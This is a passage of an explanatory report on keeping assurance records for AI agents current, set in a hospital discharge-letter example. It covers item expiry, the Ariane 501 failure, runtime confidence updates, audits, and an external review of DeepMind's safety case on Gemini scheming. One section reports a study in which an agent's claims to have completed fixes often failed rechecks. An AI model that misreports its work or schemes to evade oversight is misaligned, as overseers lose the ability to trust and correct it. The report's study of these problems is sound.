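Every record needs an expiry date as well as expiry events, because the events cover only changes that people know about. When a record expires, the item stays open, the old figure remains in the record as history, the size returns to "not sized", and any acceptance that relied on the figure ends. An owner who wants a later expiry date should supply new evidence or obtain a new acceptance.

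A closed item should reopen in any of these cases:

- New evidence contradicts the evidence that closed it.
- Somebody changes the model, tool, setting or limit on which that evidence depended.
- An item that it depends on reopens.
- A patient comes to harm, or nearly does, in the way the item describes.

These rules work only if news of a change reaches the record. In *Accountable partial understanding*, a conceptual paper on the security of agent systems, Dykstra (2026) recommends tracking assumptions so that people can invalidate whatever depends on them. The paper proposes "invalidation latency" as one test of such arrangements. The hospital could measure something similar by changing one ward's update schedule in a drill and timing how long MED-1 stays marked as current.

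To close an item, the owner needs evidence about the gap itself that comes from the current version and setting and that someone else can check. A message that the supplier has "fixed the allergy problem" is not enough. The pharmacist's 300 phone calls can't close ALL-1 either, since even a perfect result only puts the error rate below about 1%. A new allergy check with a measured miss rate would close ALL-1, but the hospital would then have to open a smaller item for the errors the new check misses.

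*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proposes a rule that no evidence transfers from one deployment to another. A hospital then could not use a neighbouring hospital's results with the same agent to discharge any of its own residual risks. This takes more work, because every hospital has to repeat the tests, but relying on evidence from another setting can do far more harm.

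### Ariane 5 Flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The heads of the European and French space agencies immediately set up an independent inquiry, according to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996). The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software reused from Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. One part aligned the system before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, this let launch teams restart the countdown quickly after a last-minute halt, which they had done once, in 1989. The feature had no purpose on Ariane 5, but the engineers kept it so that the software would be the same as on the earlier rockets.

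This part calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it into a 16-bit integer. On Ariane 5 the value exceeded 32,767, the largest such an integer can hold, and the computer shut down, as its specification required after any software error. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then processed diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

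The engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and believed that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true in practice for Ariane 4, but horizontal velocity built up five times as fast on Ariane 5. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and the project partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification.

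The source code did not include the reasons for the decision. The Board concluded that the volume of documents had "essentially obscured, though not deliberately" the assumption from outside reviewers. A live record that prompted a new check would have needed entries like these:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The horizontal bias stays within the 16-bit limit for as long as the alignment software runs |
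| Gap | Nothing prevents a shutdown if the value exceeds the limit |
| Assumption | The rocket follows an Ariane 4 trajectory for the first 40 seconds of flight |
| Size | The highest value expected on that trajectory, and its margin below 32,767 |
| Severity | Loss of the rocket, because the backup runs the same software |
| Owner | A named engineer with the authority to order a new analysis |
| Required action | Recalculate the highest value for every new trajectory |
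| Expiry | Any change of rocket or trajectory |

The last entry is the most important. An expiry date alone would have helped little, because each successful Ariane 4 flight would have seemed a good reason to renew the record. The owner would also have needed Ariane 5's trajectory, which the partners had left out of the specification.

A realistic test could have exposed the fault even without a record. In 1992 the project decided to leave the real reference systems out of its full flight simulations, partly because it considered them fully qualified on their own. The Board recommended that engineers identify the implicit assumptions in flight software, state every restriction on equipment, and include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. It also asked reviewers to judge the substance of arguments instead of confirming that somebody had verified them. The Board acknowledged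 that the programme's reviews had successfully handled thousands of other problems, and that design errors like this are hard to spot.

### Safety cases updated in operation

Engineers who work on *continuous safety assurance* try to keep a safety argument valid by monitoring the system in use and updating the argument when something changes. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that most monitors report only whether the system has broken a constraint, without estimating how likely a failure is.

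Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, turn such reports into numbers. They attach a *safety performance indicator*, a measurement with a threshold, to a claim. Observations within the threshold count as successes (*r*) and the rest as violations (*s*). Three shares that add up to 1 then describe the evidence:

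- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

With no observations, uncertainty is 1, which corresponds to "not sized" in ALL-1. Ten successes give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. If three of the ten observations are violations instead, belief is 0.58 and disbelief is 0.25. Successes raise confidence in the claim gradually, while violations immediately move some belief to disbelief, a penalty deliberately harsher than ordinary probability theory requires.

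Herd and colleagues tried the method on a simulated vehicle that detects traffic cones at roadworks. An image counted as a violation if the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones. When the detector missed several cones, probably because they were partly hidden, belief in it fell and then recovered slowly. A short night-time run left some uncertainty because it produced too little evidence. The method can also raise uncertainty as evidence ages.

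The position of every cone was known in the simulator, but a hospital doesn't know which letters are wrong until somebody checks them. A pharmacist's weekly check of random letters would be a safer indicator than clinicians' corrections. If tired clinicians stopped reading the medicines in the letters, corrections would fall to zero and confidence in the checker would rise.

Someone also has to decide what a violation means. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, recommends finding the root cause, then either adjusting the assumptions and thresholds or restructuring the argument. Raising the threshold is the easiest way to make a violation disappear, so the hospital should require the medical director's acceptance first.

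These methods are not yet routine for AI agents. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds that most work on monitoring describes local safeguards without connecting them to requirements and to records an auditor could use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still treats linking claims, evidence and assumptions as a goal for future research. One exception is a project described in the literature review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), in which monitoring can trigger a new safety evaluation.

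Safety cases for frontier models can go out of date as models change. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The argument relies on the model's lack of stealth and of situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances. DeepMind expected the argument to hold for immediate successors within four months, but did not tie that period to measurable conditions. Developers work to improve situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth, the reviewers point out, because these make a model more useful. The reviewers want explicit triggers for re-evaluation, and warn that even a good safety case "degrades silently" without a way to maintain it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*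 (2025) similarly asks for more detail on what would make an update necessary under a framework in which safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

### Auditing the account

An auditor has to find out whether people are looking after the open items, whether the closed items deserved to close, and whether any items are missing. The first two need only the account itself and some repeated checks. Suppose the hospital has 40 open items and 60 closed ones:

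| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Open items with no owner, or whose owner has left | 3 of 40 |
| Open items past their date | 6 of 40 |
| Open items whose date somebody extended without new evidence | 5 of 40 |
| Closed items with no evidence attached | 9 of 60 |
| Closed items with evidence that fail when the auditor repeats the check | 4 of 20 sampled |

The third measure is needed because owners can reduce the second to zero by moving dates. The hospital should immediately reopen the nine closed items that lack evidence. For the last measure, the auditor picks 20 of the other 51 closed items at random, because owners would tend to offer their best work. Four failures in 20 are compatible with a true failure rate from about 6% to 44%, so the hospital should check the remaining 31 as well. If a year's account had hundreds of closed items, the auditor could check every critical one and a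 random sample of the rest.

Missing items are harder to count. They include gaps nobody noticed and records that a summary or memory step lost. The auditor can ask an outsider who hasn't seen the hospital's account to list the gaps in a set of letters. Suppose the hospital has listed 12 gaps and the outsider lists 10, including 6 that the hospital also listed. If the two searches were independent and every gap was equally easy to find, the estimated total would be 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they found 16, so about 4 are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because a gap that one search misses is often hard for the other to find too.

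### Ten "PASS" claims checked again

Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, rechecked fixes that an agent had declared complete. The agent coordinates AITRAP, a live platform with 19 agents, and announces when it has repaired the platform's software. The researchers extracted 18 distinct fixes from 179 announcements between 31 August and 12 October 2026. Ten of these were claims about code in a particular file, which the researchers could check by reading it.

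They confirmed six of the ten and failed the other four. Half of the eight announcements that gave enough detail to be checked also failed.

The code existed in all four failed cases, so the 40% failure rate does not mean that 40% of the fixes were missing. In two cases, the code was in a different file from the one announced. In the third, it was in a file with the right name but in a directory outside the search. In the fourth, it was in the named file, and the researchers could not reproduce their own verdict. The paper's totals still count two of the four as absent from the searched code. The study does show that the announcements were a poor guide to where the fixes were.

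Ten cases can establish very little about agents in general. The 95% confidence interval for the pass rate runs from 26% to 88%. That range would apply to other systems only if the ten claims were a random sample of such claims, but they all come from one agent on one platform. The researchers operated that agent and checked its claims themselves. They read the code without running it, so the six confirmed fixes may not work. They also read it up to six weeks after the announcements, so someone could have changed it by then.

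The study is more useful as a model for an audit, because its checks followed fixed rules and took little judgement. The fourth failure shows why an auditor should write down the exact rule she applied, since without it nobody can tell whether the closure or the audit was at fault.

### Two rates for unsupported claims

An audit can also start from the finished output. Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, propose keeping a trace of each run, which includes every agent's actions, their results, links to the evidence and the verdicts of any checks. They split the final response into separate claims and define two rates:

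- The *unsupported-claim rate* is the number of claims without sufficient evidence in the trace, divided by all claims in the final response.
- The *propagated unsupported-claim rate* is the number of those unsupported claims that a later step also used, divided by all claims in the final response.

Suppose the hospital's agents could also book tests and order medicines, and a letter contained eight claims:

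| Claim in the letter | Evidence in the trace | Later step that used it |
|---|---|---|
| The patient had pneumonia | Chart | None |
| She takes 3 mg of warfarin a day | Prescribing record | An agent books a blood test |
| She takes 2.5 mg of bisoprolol a day | Prescribing record | None |
| She has no known allergies | None | An agent orders amoxicillin, a type of penicillin |
| Her kidneys work normally | None | An agent chooses the dose |
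| She lives alone | None | None |
| Her oxygen level is normal | Chart | None |
| She has an X-ray on 2 November | Booking system | None |

Three of the eight claims have no evidence, so the unsupported-claim rate is 37.5%. Agents acted on two of those three, so the propagated rate is 25%. Those two claims most need attention, since a wrong entry about allergies could now lead to a dangerous prescription. Unsupported claims may still be true, and this patient may well have no allergies.

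Both rates can be misleading. If an agent guessed the patient's weight and used the guess to set a dose, but the letter did not mention the weight, the guess would not count in either rate. Adding eight well-supported but trivial facts to the letter would halve both rates without making anyone safer. The rates also depend on how the evidence is judged to be sufficient, and the judge may be a language model that makes its own mistakes.

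Paduraru and colleagues define these measures but report no empirical study, so their paper doesn't show what a normal rate is. The traces might also be useful for reopening items, because they store what is needed to replay a failure. A team could rerun old failures after changing a prompt, a policy or a service.

### Why teams leave items out

A ward that reports 25 open items looks worse than one that reports five, even if its staff only searched harder. If managers reward the shorter list, staff on the first ward will learn to report fewer items. They could also list every item but bury the allergy gap in nineteenth place, between a formatting fault and a spelling mistake. At the Nimrod handover, BAE Systems withheld the number of hazards it had left open.

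Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken safety cases that developers write themselves. DeepMind listed several defeaters, or reasons its argument might fail, and expected the argument to hold anyway, but it did not estimate the size of the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. The reviewers also found reasons to doubt a central premise, that an AI would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm. For example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike involved no stealth but crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024.

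Their main remedy is outside review. Six people each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months. They formed their own views on several questions before discussing them, and they set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the authors' natural bias toward finding it safe. The review is good evidence that outsiders can find serious doubts with limited access, but weaker evidence of how much a review adds, because it was not compared with an internal team's work and the reviewers noticed many of the doubts on first reading. They also judged the case as if it supported a deployment decision, although it may have been only a research exercise.

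The review recommends two further measures: a no-blame culture in which people treat challenge as healthy, and naming the organisation as the author of the safety case. Naming the organisation protects individuals from blame for an honest list, but each item still needs a named owner. The review did not test whether either measure makes people report more.

Publishing a record exposes a developer to criticism that it could avoid by staying silent. DeepMind's case was unusually explicit about its weak points, which made detailed criticism possible, and the reviewers acknowledge that such criticism might discourage others from publishing. Developers can also have good reasons for secrecy, since a list of unchecked items could help an attacker. When a developer withholds evidence for such reasons, the reviewers suggest that it state that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument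 and, where possible, show it to trusted outsiders.

The medical director could remove some of the pressure by asking each ward for its three most serious open items, and what it has done about them, instead of a total. If a ward reports none, he could send an outsider to check.
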